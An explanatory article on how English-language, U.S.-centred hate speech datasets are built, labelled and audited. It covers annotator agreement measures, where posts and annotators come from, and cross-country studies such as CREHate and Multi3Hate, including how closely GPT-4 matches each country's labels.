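# Limits of English-language and U.S.-centred hate speech datasets for other countries and persecuted groups

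## What hate speech datasets are and how they are labelled

A hate speech dataset is a collection of posts, usually from social media, that people have labelled with terms such as "hateful", "offensive" or "neither". Researchers and companies use the labelled posts to train software to predict the labels of posts nobody has read. They need the software because of the volume of posts. *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023) cites Meta's own figures for the second quarter of 2022, when hate speech accounted for 0.02% of content views on Facebook but the company took down more than 13.5 million pieces of it.

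Software trained this way reproduces the labellers' judgements. The labellers of several well-known English datasets all lived in the United States or Canada.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech here means language that attacks or demeans people because of an identity such as religion, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Offensive language is a broader category that includes insults, profanity and other objectionable language, whether or not it attacks an identity. Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines this definition at length.

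Suppose a player who has just lost a game sends the other player the post "I hate you". The post is toxic because it is rude and might make the other player leave, and many readers would call it mildly offensive. It is not hate speech under the definition above, because it does not concern the other player's identity. Röttger uses the same three words to show that definitions of hate speech differ. Law-like definitions exclude the post because they count only abuse aimed at a protected group (one that a law or policy lists), while looser definitions, which count anything that seems to express hate, may include it. Conversely, a sentence such as "People of that faith should not be allowed to teach" attacks a group without using a rude word.

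Researchers often conflate these concepts. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found that some use toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning that the two differ.

### One tweet, from collection to removal

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used dataset in enough detail to follow a single tweet through it. The tweet's writer asked why there was no boycott of the "racist 'redskins'" and added the hashtag #ChangeTheName. "Redskins" is a slur for Native Americans and was then the name of Washington's American football team. The writer wanted the team to drop the name.

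Davidson and colleagues started from a list of words that internet users had reported to the website Hatebase as hateful. They searched Twitter for those words, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found (85.4 million tweets) and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a word from the list. The football tweet was presumably included because it contained "redskins". Others were included because they contained "bird" or "charlie", which are also on the list. The sample excluded hate speech that used none of the listed words.

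The next step was to find annotators, the people who read posts and label them. Davidson and colleagues hired theirs through CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing website where many people do small tasks for small payments. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, used a similar site, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They paid each person $1 to rate 20 comments in a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. Researchers can restrict who takes part, and this is one way a dataset becomes tied to a particular country. Kumar and colleagues admitted only residents of the United States. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, admitted workers from the United States and Canada, as did *COBRA Frames* (2023). Davidson and colleagues do not report where their annotators lived.

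The annotators received a definition of hate speech, a paragraph explaining it and an instruction to consider the context as well as the words. They then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for detection models whose creators reused the data, reports that 92% of the tweets had three annotators and the rest had four to nine.

Datasets normally use only a few raters per comment because of cost. Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments, and checked how many ratings it took for the running average to come within 10% of the ten-person average. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five were enough for 78%, so they settled on five. For the other 22%, the average of five ratings was still more than 10% away from the ten-person average.

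Davidson and colleagues then gave each tweet the label that most of its annotators had chosen. Most annotators labelled the football tweet as hate speech, which is nearly the opposite of what its author meant. Davidson and colleagues suspect that annotators skimmed such tweets and reacted to the slur. An annotator who had never heard of the team would have had even less context for judging the tweet.

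A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. Annotators labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3% unanimously, so at least one annotator disagreed on roughly three in four of the tweets labelled hate speech.

To train their model, Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each word, short phrase and other feature of a tweet a numerical weight and adjusts the weights until the totals match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. Newer systems mostly start from a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, 55.4% of which used such models. Both kinds of model give a new post a score for each label. Davidson and colleagues' model scored the football tweet highest for "offensive", which was arguably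 more accurate than the label it had been trained on.

A post's hate speech score has no effect until someone sets a threshold for acting on it. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model on Facebook and Instagram predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The threshold is a policy choice. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). A post that the old threshold would have removed could now stay up with the same score.

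Kumar and colleagues found that where Perspective API rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine people in ten would object. Hartmann and colleagues partly attribute this to Jigsaw normalising the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, which is unlike any real forum. The documentation for the forum software Discourse gives a mild example of what can result: with the default thresholds, its Perspective plug-in would flag a post in which the writer swears while telling a friend that he loves him.

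Jigsaw will switch Perspective off after December 31, 2026, and the large platforms are moving to newer systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But people at Meta still write the policies and train the systems. The company also compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it, so it still matters whose judgement counts as correct.

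### Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same label. Suppose two annotators label ten posts. They agree that four are hateful and four are not, and they disagree on the other two, so their agreement is 80%. In a second set of ten posts, where hate is rare, they agree that eight are not hateful and disagree on the other two. Their agreement is again 80%, although they never agreed that a post was hateful.

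Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is 0.2 in both batches. Chance disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from a batch's 20, without replacement, differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first batch has ten labels of each kind, so chance disagreement is 2 × 10 × 10 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.526 and alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.526 = 0.62. The second has 18 labels of one kind and 2 of the other, so chance disagreement is 2 × 18 × 2 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.189 and alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.189 = −0.06.

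Real datasets show the same pattern. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that all annotators agreed on about 75% of the posts in an English dataset from the social network Gab and 76% in a dataset in Yorùbá, a West African language. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, is 0.28 for the English dataset and 0.71 for the Yorùbá one. Fewer than a tenth of the Gab posts are labelled as hate, so annotators who mostly answer "not hate" will often agree even if they disagree about the difficult ones.

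Values well below 1 are common in this field. Sap and colleagues report 82.4% agreement and an average alpha of 0.45. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives 0.42 for HateXplain, an English dataset with three annotators per post, and 0.75 for a Brazilian dataset in which two experts only had to decide whether a comment was offensive.

### Measuring the model

Two further measures of the trained model are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the posts it flags that annotators labelled hateful. Recall is the share of the posts annotators labelled hateful that it flags. If annotators labelled 10 posts out of 100 hateful, and the model flags 12 posts, including 6 of those 10, its precision is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50, and its recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. The model has labelled 90% of all the posts correctly, which is higher than either figure, but a model that flagged nothing would also be correct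 on 90%.

Davidson and colleagues report an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90. For hate speech alone the figures are 0.44 and 0.61, so more than half of the tweets the model classified as hate speech had a different label in the dataset. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers trained the final model on the whole dataset and then tested it on the same tweets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews experiments that tested models on datasets they were not trained on. Some models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by around 30 points out of 100.

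Both measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. The football tweet therefore counts as the model's mistake, although the annotators had misread it. If all the annotators live in one country, perfect precision and recall would mean only that the model's labels always match theirs. A test on the same labels cannot show whether people elsewhere would agree.

### Written rules or personal opinions

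How to interpret disagreement between annotators depends on what the researchers asked them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines give annotators a written definition to apply regardless of their own views, which a company needs if it wants software to enforce its rules. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views, which a researcher needs in order to learn what people find hateful.

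To see how much the instructions matter, they gave 200 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets to three groups of 20 Mechanical Turk workers, all in the United Kingdom. Fleiss' kappa, used in the results below, is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
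| A question about criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last row is the one that a dataset builder should worry about. A short definition looks prescriptive, but the people who received it agreed no more than the people who gave their opinions. (The original annotators had split on every one of these tweets, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.)

Suppose annotators in Kenya and Canada label the same 100 posts and the two countries differ on 30. If the guidelines were descriptive, the differences show that people in the two countries hold different views, and neither side is wrong. Some of the differences will also come from careless answers, which are hard to separate out. If the guidelines were prescriptive, the differences mean that somebody misapplied the definition or did not recognise a local slur, or that the definition has a gap.

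Many datasets leave it unclear whether annotators were meant to give their own opinion or apply a shared standard (the prescriptive approach). Röttger and colleagues examined 11 English datasets and could not clearly classify two of them, including Davidson and colleagues'. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reproduces instructions for labelling tweets about Covid-19 that ask "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?" and then tell annotators to judge independently of their own opinion. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most existing datasets should ideally be prescriptive, because they are meant for training models that need consistent labels.

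The labels would still reflect a particular country's norms, because somebody has to choose the definition of hate speech. The First Amendment protects hate speech in the United States, as Davidson and colleagues point out, while Britain, Canada and France have laws against it. Lists of protected groups differ too. Röttger notes that one American employment law protects military veterans, and that the United Arab Emirates does not treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. Annotators could apply an imported definition with near-perfect agreement and still produce labels that do not suit the place where the model will be used.

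### Two problems

In a paragraph on the limitations of *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) name both problems that the following sections cover. Their model predicts how members of a post's target group, the group that the post attacks or demeans, would rate it. They used data from Kumar and colleagues, whose annotators lived in the United States, and from Sap and colleagues, whose annotators lived in the United States or Canada.

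Hate speech labels made in one country may not be valid in another. Fleisig and colleagues write that it is unclear how to extend their work to groups that face severe harm in other countries but perhaps not in the United States or Canada. U.S. annotators may never have encountered the insults used against such a group in its own country.

Members of the group a post targets often disagree with the majority about it. Fleisig and colleagues argue that these members are usually well placed to judge the post, but a majority vote can discard their view. About 4% of the annotators in Sap and colleagues' pool were Black. If three annotators were drawn at random from such a pool for each post, about 88% of posts would have no Black annotator, and a single Black annotator could always be outvoted by the other two. To recover the group's view, researchers have to know which annotators belong to it,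 and they usually find out by asking. Fleisig and colleagues warn that in a country that persecutes the group, it may be unsafe for members to identify themselves and label data.

Collecting more data does not by itself solve the problem. Researchers can recruit annotators in the country concerned and ask about their identities, but this could endanger annotators from persecuted groups. Fleisig and colleagues raise this possibility but cite no case of harm. Some researchers outside North America already ask such questions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists an Indonesian dataset, IndoToxic2024, that records its annotators' religion, ethnicity, LGBTQ+ status and vote for president.

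## Finding out where a dataset's posts and annotators come from

Anyone who plans to use a hate speech dataset in a particular country should first read its documentation, find out where its posters and annotators lived, and compare both groups with the population the model will serve. Knowing the language is not enough, because a word's meaning can differ between countries. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paki", which is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain.

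Old datasets need the same check as new ones, because researchers keep using them. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) uses HateXplain and the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected.

### Read the documentation

An auditor should start with the paper or README file that accompanies the dataset, and record the countries of the posts, annotators and researchers separately, because none of them can be inferred from another. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets by country, separates the country a dataset represents from the country where its creators work. It also grades the evidence for the represented country as explicit, inferred or unattributed, and does not accept language alone as explicit evidence.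 The same grades work for annotators. "We admitted only residents of the United States" is explicit evidence of where they live, while "We hired workers on Mechanical Turk" leaves their country unattributed, even if the researchers work at an American university.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found no information about who the annotators were for 78 of them. Only 18 of the 135 gave the annotators' nationality, country of origin or a similar clue to their location.

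Merged datasets take longer to audit because each part has its own history and its own documentation to check. Social Bias Frames contains 44,671 posts. Sap and colleagues took 11,864 of them from an earlier dataset by Founta and colleagues and 3,008 from one by Davidson and colleagues. They then had their own workers label these posts, so the posts and their labels come from different projects. The English benchmark in *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) combines 360,493 comments from many older collections.

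The language of the posts is the easiest to establish, and three reviews have counted datasets by language. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) covers the most datasets.

| Review | Datasets | Languages | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 492 | 49 | 61% |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 75 | 8 | 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | 135 | 36 | 41% |

The reviews differ in what they counted. Yu and colleagues stopped at March 2022, read only papers written in English, and included related topics such as cyberbullying. Tonneau and colleagues started with 143 candidate datasets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They kept the 75 that concerned hate speech, came with documentation and were available.

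They also disagree about whether the share of datasets in English is falling. Tonneau and colleagues report that it fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. These figures look like running totals, since 29 of all 75 datasets is also 39%. If so, the share among the newest datasets was probably even lower. Wang and colleagues looked for the same decline, but the English share in their collection stayed stable. They suggest that different search methods may explain the disagreement. It is safer to say that datasets in other languages have become much more common than to say that English is losing its lead.

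### Locate the authors of the posts

Tonneau and colleagues then tried to find out which countries the posts came from. They did this only for tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish, which are each spoken in many countries.

The researchers first needed the tweets' ID numbers, which some dataset creators publish and others supply on request. They could then ask Twitter for any coordinates attached to a tweet and the location the user had typed into their profile. Only 1–2% of tweets have coordinates, so most of the evidence came from profiles. The researchers used Google's geocoding service, which turns place names into map locations, to convert the profile text into a country. They decided against using time zones, because countries that share a language can also share a time zone, and against guessing from dialect, which earlier work had found unreliable.

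At each stage they lost posts:

| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in all the surveyed datasets | 623,272 | 478,326 | 48,861 |
| Tweets with an ID | 155,974 | 456,892 | 24,752 |
| Tweets with some location information | 64,057 | 251,178 | 14,684 |
| Tweets with a country | 50,116 | 247,408 | 13,273 |
| Share of all posts with a country | 8% | 52% | 27% |

Most of the English-language authors whose locations were identified were in the United States and the United Kingdom. The Arabic data came mainly from Jordan, and the Spanish data mainly from Chile and Spain.

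The geocoding was accurate. In a hand check of 50 profile locations per language, the service had chosen the right country for 92–96%. In a separate sample of locations the service had failed to place, a person could have placed 12–16%, typically ones that used a flag emoji or a nickname such as "Down Under".

The posts without a known location are a much bigger problem. Only about 8% of the English posts have a country, and there is no reason to think they are typical. Some tweets had disappeared from Twitter before the study, and people in some countries may be more willing than others to state their location. Suppose a country accounts for 5% of the located English posts. If none of the unlocated posts came from there, its share of all English posts would be 0.4%, and if all of them did, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone cannot rule them out. The finding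 that American and British authors dominate is believable mainly because it fits what Tonneau and colleagues found about English-language Twitter as a whole.

For posts from other websites, an auditor has to rely on how the researchers collected them. One German dataset in the survey consists of 85,000 comments from the newspaper Rheinische Post, which is fair evidence of a German readership. Search words can also help if they are specific to a country, which general English swear words are not. Chile's large share of the Spanish tweets comes from a dataset whose creators searched for Chilean expressions.

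### Locate the annotators

Fleisig and colleagues used two North American datasets whose annotators are clearly documented. Sap and colleagues say they adopt a "U.S. sociocultural lens", and 82% of their workers were White. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate comments, of whom 71% were White and not Hispanic.

An English dataset's annotators can come mostly from outside the United States. For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Founta and colleagues paid CrowdFlower workers to label 80,000 English tweets and first asked each worker's nationality. The workers came from 114 countries; 48% were Venezuelan, 9.8% American, 6.3% Egyptian and 4% Indian. More than half reported an income below €10,000 a year.

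Knowing that a dataset was annotated through CrowdFlower therefore isn't enough to identify the annotators' country, or even a typical mix of countries. *Mean Birds* (2017) describes another CrowdFlower job, in which workers from 56 countries, many of them from the United States, Venezuela, Russia and Nigeria, judged whether Twitter users were bullies or aggressors. The creators of an Arabic dataset in Tonneau and colleagues' survey also used CrowdFlower, but admitted only Arabic speakers with IP addresses in the Middle East.

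Many papers name only the platform the posts came from. Tonneau and colleagues checked whether dataset creators had reported where both the posts and the annotators came from, leaving out datasets of invented posts. In 66% of the Spanish datasets and 63% of the Arabic ones, the creators had reported both, and the two matched at least partly. No creators of English datasets had reported both. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that creators of Arabic datasets have to think about origin because a Syrian annotator may not understand a Moroccan post. Creators of English datasets may treat English as American.

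The appendix to their paper makes it possible to test how far the American premise holds. It describes the annotators of 24 datasets that are only in English, and gives a country or nationality for seven:

- Two used annotators in the United States.
- Four used wholly or mostly British annotators.
- One is the dataset by Founta and colleagues.

For another eight, the appendix names only a crowdsourcing platform, and for the remaining nine it gives only descriptions such as "experts" or "students". Some of the original papers give more detail. Wang and colleagues' list of datasets with location information includes three of those nine, among them HateCheck, but omits both of the American ones. An auditor should check the original paper rather than rely on a survey's summary.

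We have good evidence that American annotators dominate some datasets, including two that researchers still use to study disagreement, but not that they dominate English datasets in general, because the appendix gives no country for most of the 24. Davidson and colleagues' annotators, for example, may have been mostly American or mostly Venezuelan. The correct audit entry for such a dataset is "unknown", and the next step is to write to its creators. If they don't know either, the user can have local people relabel a sample of the posts. If all the annotators are known to be American, the user can recruit people elsewhere without contacting the creators first.

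The kind of location a paper reports also matters. Kumar and colleagues used residence, Founta and colleagues asked for nationality, and the locations in the Arabic dataset came from internet addresses. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), an assessment of how papers from 2018 to 2025 report on their annotators, interprets nationality as country of birth. A person born in Lagos who has lived in Toronto for twenty years would count as Canadian by residence and Nigerian by birth. She may know Nigerian insults from her childhood but not those used during Nigeria's last election.

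### Compare both with the population the model will serve

A representation ratio shows how far a country's share of a dataset departs from its share of some larger population:

representation ratio = country's share of the dataset's authors ÷ country's share of the reference population

A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal. A ratio of 2 means that the country has twice its share, and 0.5 means that it has half. (On Tonneau and colleagues' map, a country with half its share has the value −2.)

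The Arabic data allow a rough calculation using posts instead of authors. One dataset contains 403,688 tweets in Jordanian Arabic, which is 84.4% of the 478,326 Arabic posts in the whole survey. Assuming a round figure of 3% for Jordan's share of the world's Arabic speakers, its share of the posts is about 28 times its share of the speakers (84.4 ÷ 3). All the other Arabic-speaking countries together have 97% of the speakers and at most 15.6% of the posts, so their ratio is at most 0.16.

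Whether a country is overrepresented in a dataset depends on the reference population. Tonneau and colleagues used three: people who tweeted in the dataset's language during one 24-hour period in September 2022, people who use Facebook and Instagram in that language, and all its speakers. Compared with the second and third populations, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia are overrepresented in the English data, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan are underrepresented.

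The English datasets look much better when compared with Twitter's users. The correlation between countries' shares of the datasets and their shares of Twitter users is 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It is 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic. Twitter's user base therefore explains much of the imbalance in English, while in Spanish and Arabic the researchers' decision to study a particular country matters more. But a few large countries alone can produce a high correlation, and Tonneau and colleagues still found large gaps between the English datasets and Twitter.

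The right population to compare a dataset against is the one the model will serve. For a model that moderates a Kenyan newspaper's comments, that is the people who comment there rather than the world's English speakers.

Even a perfect ratio of 1 may leave too little data. At that ratio, a country with 1% of the world's English speakers contributes 100 posts to a dataset of 10,000 English posts. If 5% of them are hateful, as in Davidson and colleagues' data, the country has five examples of hate speech, far too few to train or test a model for it. An auditor should report the number of posts next to the ratio.

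*Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) uses a similar measure for whole languages, the number of catalogued datasets per million speakers. This measure helps to identify neglected languages, but it gives a single figure for English, so it cannot distinguish Nigeria from the United States.

The same formula works for annotators. It isn't needed for the data of Sap and colleagues or of Kumar and colleagues, because neither pool included annotators living in Kenya, India or any other excluded country.

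### Check which groups the posts attack

A dataset from the right country can still contain nothing about the group its user is worried about. Yu and colleagues found that 36% of their 492 datasets named no specific target group. Race was a target in 38%, gender in 35%, religion in 32% and sexual orientation in 22%, while few datasets covered age, body image or social class. The most frequent target was race in English datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones.

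Such broad categories help little with a persecuted group. Yu and colleagues do not separate hatred of Muslims from hatred of Christians, and leave the coverage of persecuted minorities to future research. Tonneau and colleagues mention the Fulani, an ethnic group often targeted by online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain. An English dataset could contain thousands of racist posts and none about the Fulani, and a model trained on it might miss attacks on them.

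The list of groups in a paper may not match the posts. Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely cited English datasets and compared the groups named in each paper's definition of hate speech with the groups its creators used in sampling, labelling or analysis. The two lists matched exactly in only three cases. In seven, the definition named groups but the creators never recorded which group a post attacked. Annotators often received a list of groups in their instructions but only had to answer whether a post was hateful.

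They then searched the hateful posts for words associated with 11 kinds of identity. In Davidson and colleagues' data, 33% of the hateful tweets contained words about race, 23% about gender, 23% about sexual orientation and only 2% about religion. That 2% is more informative than the paper's definition for somebody who wants to detect religious hatred. In some of the datasets that named their targets, one kind of identity that the creators had not named accounted for up to 16% of the hateful posts.

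Keyword searches are crude. Yu and colleagues checked 33 of the matches by hand and found the right target in 21, and they did not measure how many relevant posts the search missed. An auditor could still repeat the test fairly easily, but would need a list of local names and insults for the group, from people who know those terms, and would have to read the matching posts. If a dataset of 20,000 posts yields three matches, a better list might find a few more, but the dataset is unlikely to be of much use for that group.

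### Recommendations for new datasets

Tonneau and colleagues recommend three changes:

1. Tie each dataset to a place as well as a language, for instance by searching for words that people use there or by collecting posts only from users in that place.
2. Work with annotators from the same place as the posts, and report their demographics.
3. Make the data available while protecting users' privacy, by publishing an anonymised version and giving researchers the full one on request, under conditions.

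Tonneau and colleagues did not test whether following this advice produces better models. The case for the first two changes depends on the reasonable assumption that local annotators understand local posts better. They acknowledge that a country is only a rough proxy for a culture, and that people in a diaspora often combine two cultures.

The third recommendation is hard to follow because the tweet IDs that allowed Tonneau and colleagues to find an author's country would also lead anyone else to the author's account. Many dataset creators withhold the IDs for that reason. They could instead work out the countries themselves and publish only the totals.

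Reporting annotators' backgrounds as totals can also protect them if the pool is large. A table of the religions of 17,280 raters doesn't identify anyone, but giving the city, university and religion of a team of three could be enough to identify one of them.

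## Measuring whether people in different countries label the same posts differently

Researchers use parallel annotation to find out whether people in different countries label posts differently. They ask people in several countries to label the same posts under the same instructions, then compare the labels. An audit can show that all of a dataset's annotators lived in the United States, but not whether people elsewhere would have chosen different labels. Comparing two existing datasets from different countries would not work either, because the posts and instructions would differ as well as the people.

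Measuring the effect of country also requires knowing how often groups from the same country differ. Suppose again that Kenyan and Canadian annotators differ on 30 posts out of 100. If two groups of Canadians typically differed on 28, country would explain very little of the 30, but if they differed on 5, it would explain most of them.

### Why groups from the same country disagree

Most studies treat the majority vote of a few annotators as their country's label, but a small panel's vote depends partly on who happens to be chosen. Suppose 60% of the people in a country consider a post hateful. If researchers ask five of them at random, the chance that at least three call it hateful is 0.683. The chance that two such panels from the same country reach different majorities is 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or 0.43. With panels of 25 people, that chance falls to 0.26. If 95% of people consider the post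 hateful, two panels of five would disagree only about once in 400 comparisons.

*Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agree more about comments at the extremes of a hate scale than about those in the middle. Borderline posts therefore produce disagreement between any two panels.

Researchers can measure this background disagreement by comparing random groups of labels. For each post, they pool the labels from all countries, draw two groups at random and check whether their majority votes match. Thousands of repetitions show how often random groups agree. If two countries agree clearly less often than that, then country, or something associated with it, is affecting the labels.

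### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, ran this test on CREHate, their dataset of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from Social Bias Frames, the North American dataset by Sap and colleagues. For the other 600, they asked residents of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups people there attack and with what words. They then searched Reddit and the YouTube channels of local news sites for those words, and kept 150 posts per country.

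Five people from each of those four countries and five from the United States labelled each post as hate or non-hate. All 1,061 annotators were nationals and residents of the country they represented and had spent most of their lives there. They all read the United Nations definition of hate speech and some examples.

The five countries' majority votes were unanimous on 56.2% of the posts. Four countries agreed on another 25.5%, and 18.3% split three to two. Random groups would also fall short of unanimity on many posts, so the 56.2% figure does not isolate the effect of country. Comparing two countries at a time is more informative. Lee and colleagues formed random groups 100,000 times, and these groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

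| Groups compared | Agreement | Distance from the random-group average |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% | 3.22 standard deviations above |
| Britain and the United States | about 82.5% | 1.77 above |
| Two random groups, on average | 81% | 0 |
| Two countries, average of all ten pairs | 78.8% | 2.62 below |
| Britain and Singapore | about 77% | 5.01 below |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% | 8.44 below |

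The average effect of country is small. Two random panels of five people disagree on 19 posts in 100, and panels from two different countries disagree on about 21, so most of the disagreement between two typical countries would have occurred between any two panels of that size. But some pairs of countries disagree much more often. Singapore and South Africa disagree on 26 posts in 100, compared with 16 for Australia and Britain.

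The 81% baseline probably makes the effect of country look smaller than it is, because each random group mixes people from all five countries. A more natural baseline would be how often two groups from the same country agree. Australia and Britain agreed more often than the random groups did, so two British groups might well do so too. CREHate can't be used to check this because only five Britons labelled each post, enough for one group. A repeat of the study would need at least ten people per country for each post, split into two groups.

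A post from Singapore complains that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. Most Australian and most British annotators labelled it hate, but most Singaporean annotators did not. Singaporeans presumably know the context better, but Malays are a minority in Singapore, so the Singaporean label may mostly reflect what non-Malay Singaporeans think of complaints about Malays. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing ethnic groups within the country as a next step.

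### Other explanations for the gap

Annotators in different countries may differ in more than their culture. Lee and colleagues recruited Americans through the website Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans through Tictag and everyone else through Prolific. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, which may partly reflect where its annotators were recruited.

Unstable majorities could also account for some of the disagreement between countries. Krippendorff's alpha among annotators from the same country was 0.46 for the United States but only 0.35 for South Africa and 0.34 for Singapore. If five annotators from either of the latter two countries often split three to two, a different five could easily have produced the opposite label. These two countries had the lowest internal agreement and also agreed least with each other, as one would expect if chance played a part.

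Chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement between countries. If two countries had the same standards, each would be the stricter one about half the time on the posts they disagreed about. Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test to check for this and found that one country was significantly stricter in eight of the ten pairs. They also report that countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less (a correlation of −0.66). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singapore is in four of the ten pairs and could produce most of the correlation.

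Disagreement also depends on where the posts come from. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from Social Bias Frames but only 76.2% of the newly collected ones, so a parallel study using only American material would probably understate the differences between countries.

To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 posts without a unanimous label. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. The researchers inferred these reasons from their own reading and did not ask the annotators.

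### The same test on memes in five languages

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) repeated the test with 300 English memes (pictures with captions) and their translations into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language.

Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, compared with 79% for random groups. This gap of five percentage points is more than twice the gap in CREHate, but the two gaps are almost the same in standard deviations (2.70 and 2.62) because CREHate has five times as many posts, and the standard deviation shrinks as the number of posts grows. Reports on such studies should also give the gap in percentage points, since standard deviations measure how hard a gap is to explain by chance, not how much it would matter to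 users.

Annotators from the United States and India agreed least overall, on 67% of memes. By topic, agreement was lowest on memes about transgender people, where it averaged 61% and fell to 42% between the United States and China. These figures are probably based on few memes, since this was one of 15 topics.

Germany was the only country where most annotators labelled the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" as hate speech. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported hundreds of sexual offences, which set off a national argument about refugees. An annotator who has never heard of these events sees a harmless caption about travel.

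Bui and colleagues then showed the memes on which Americans and Indians differed to seven people with ties to both countries. Of the explanations, 84.6% were classified as cultural, such as different social norms or different sensitivity about minorities, and only 5.2% as language errors. The low rate of language errors suggests that the translations were sound. The cultural share may be too high, because people who are asked why two countries disagreed tend to look for cultural reasons.

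### How closely models match each country

In 2023 Lee and colleagues also tested how often language models chose the same label as each country's majority. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the American label on 80.6% of the posts and the Singaporean label on 74.7%, with the other three countries in between. GPT-4 matched the American panels about as often as one random group of people matched another, and it matched the Singaporean panels about as often as the South African panels did.

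The noisier Singaporean labels do not seem to be the whole explanation. When Lee and colleagues kept only the posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4's accuracy was 95.3% for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. (The two sets of posts are not the same, so some of this gap may come from the posts.)

Naming a country in the prompt changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's answers but didn't bring them closer to that country's labels. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its accuracy on the Singaporean labels was 73.3%, slightly lower than when the prompt named no country.

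In Lee and colleagues' tests on CREHate, GPT-4 clearly leaned towards the American labels, but not every model did. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was more accurate on the Singaporean labels (71.9%) than on the American ones (70.6%), and Google's Flan-T5 was least accurate on the American ones. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it summarises CREHate as revealing a systematic alignment between language models and American norms.

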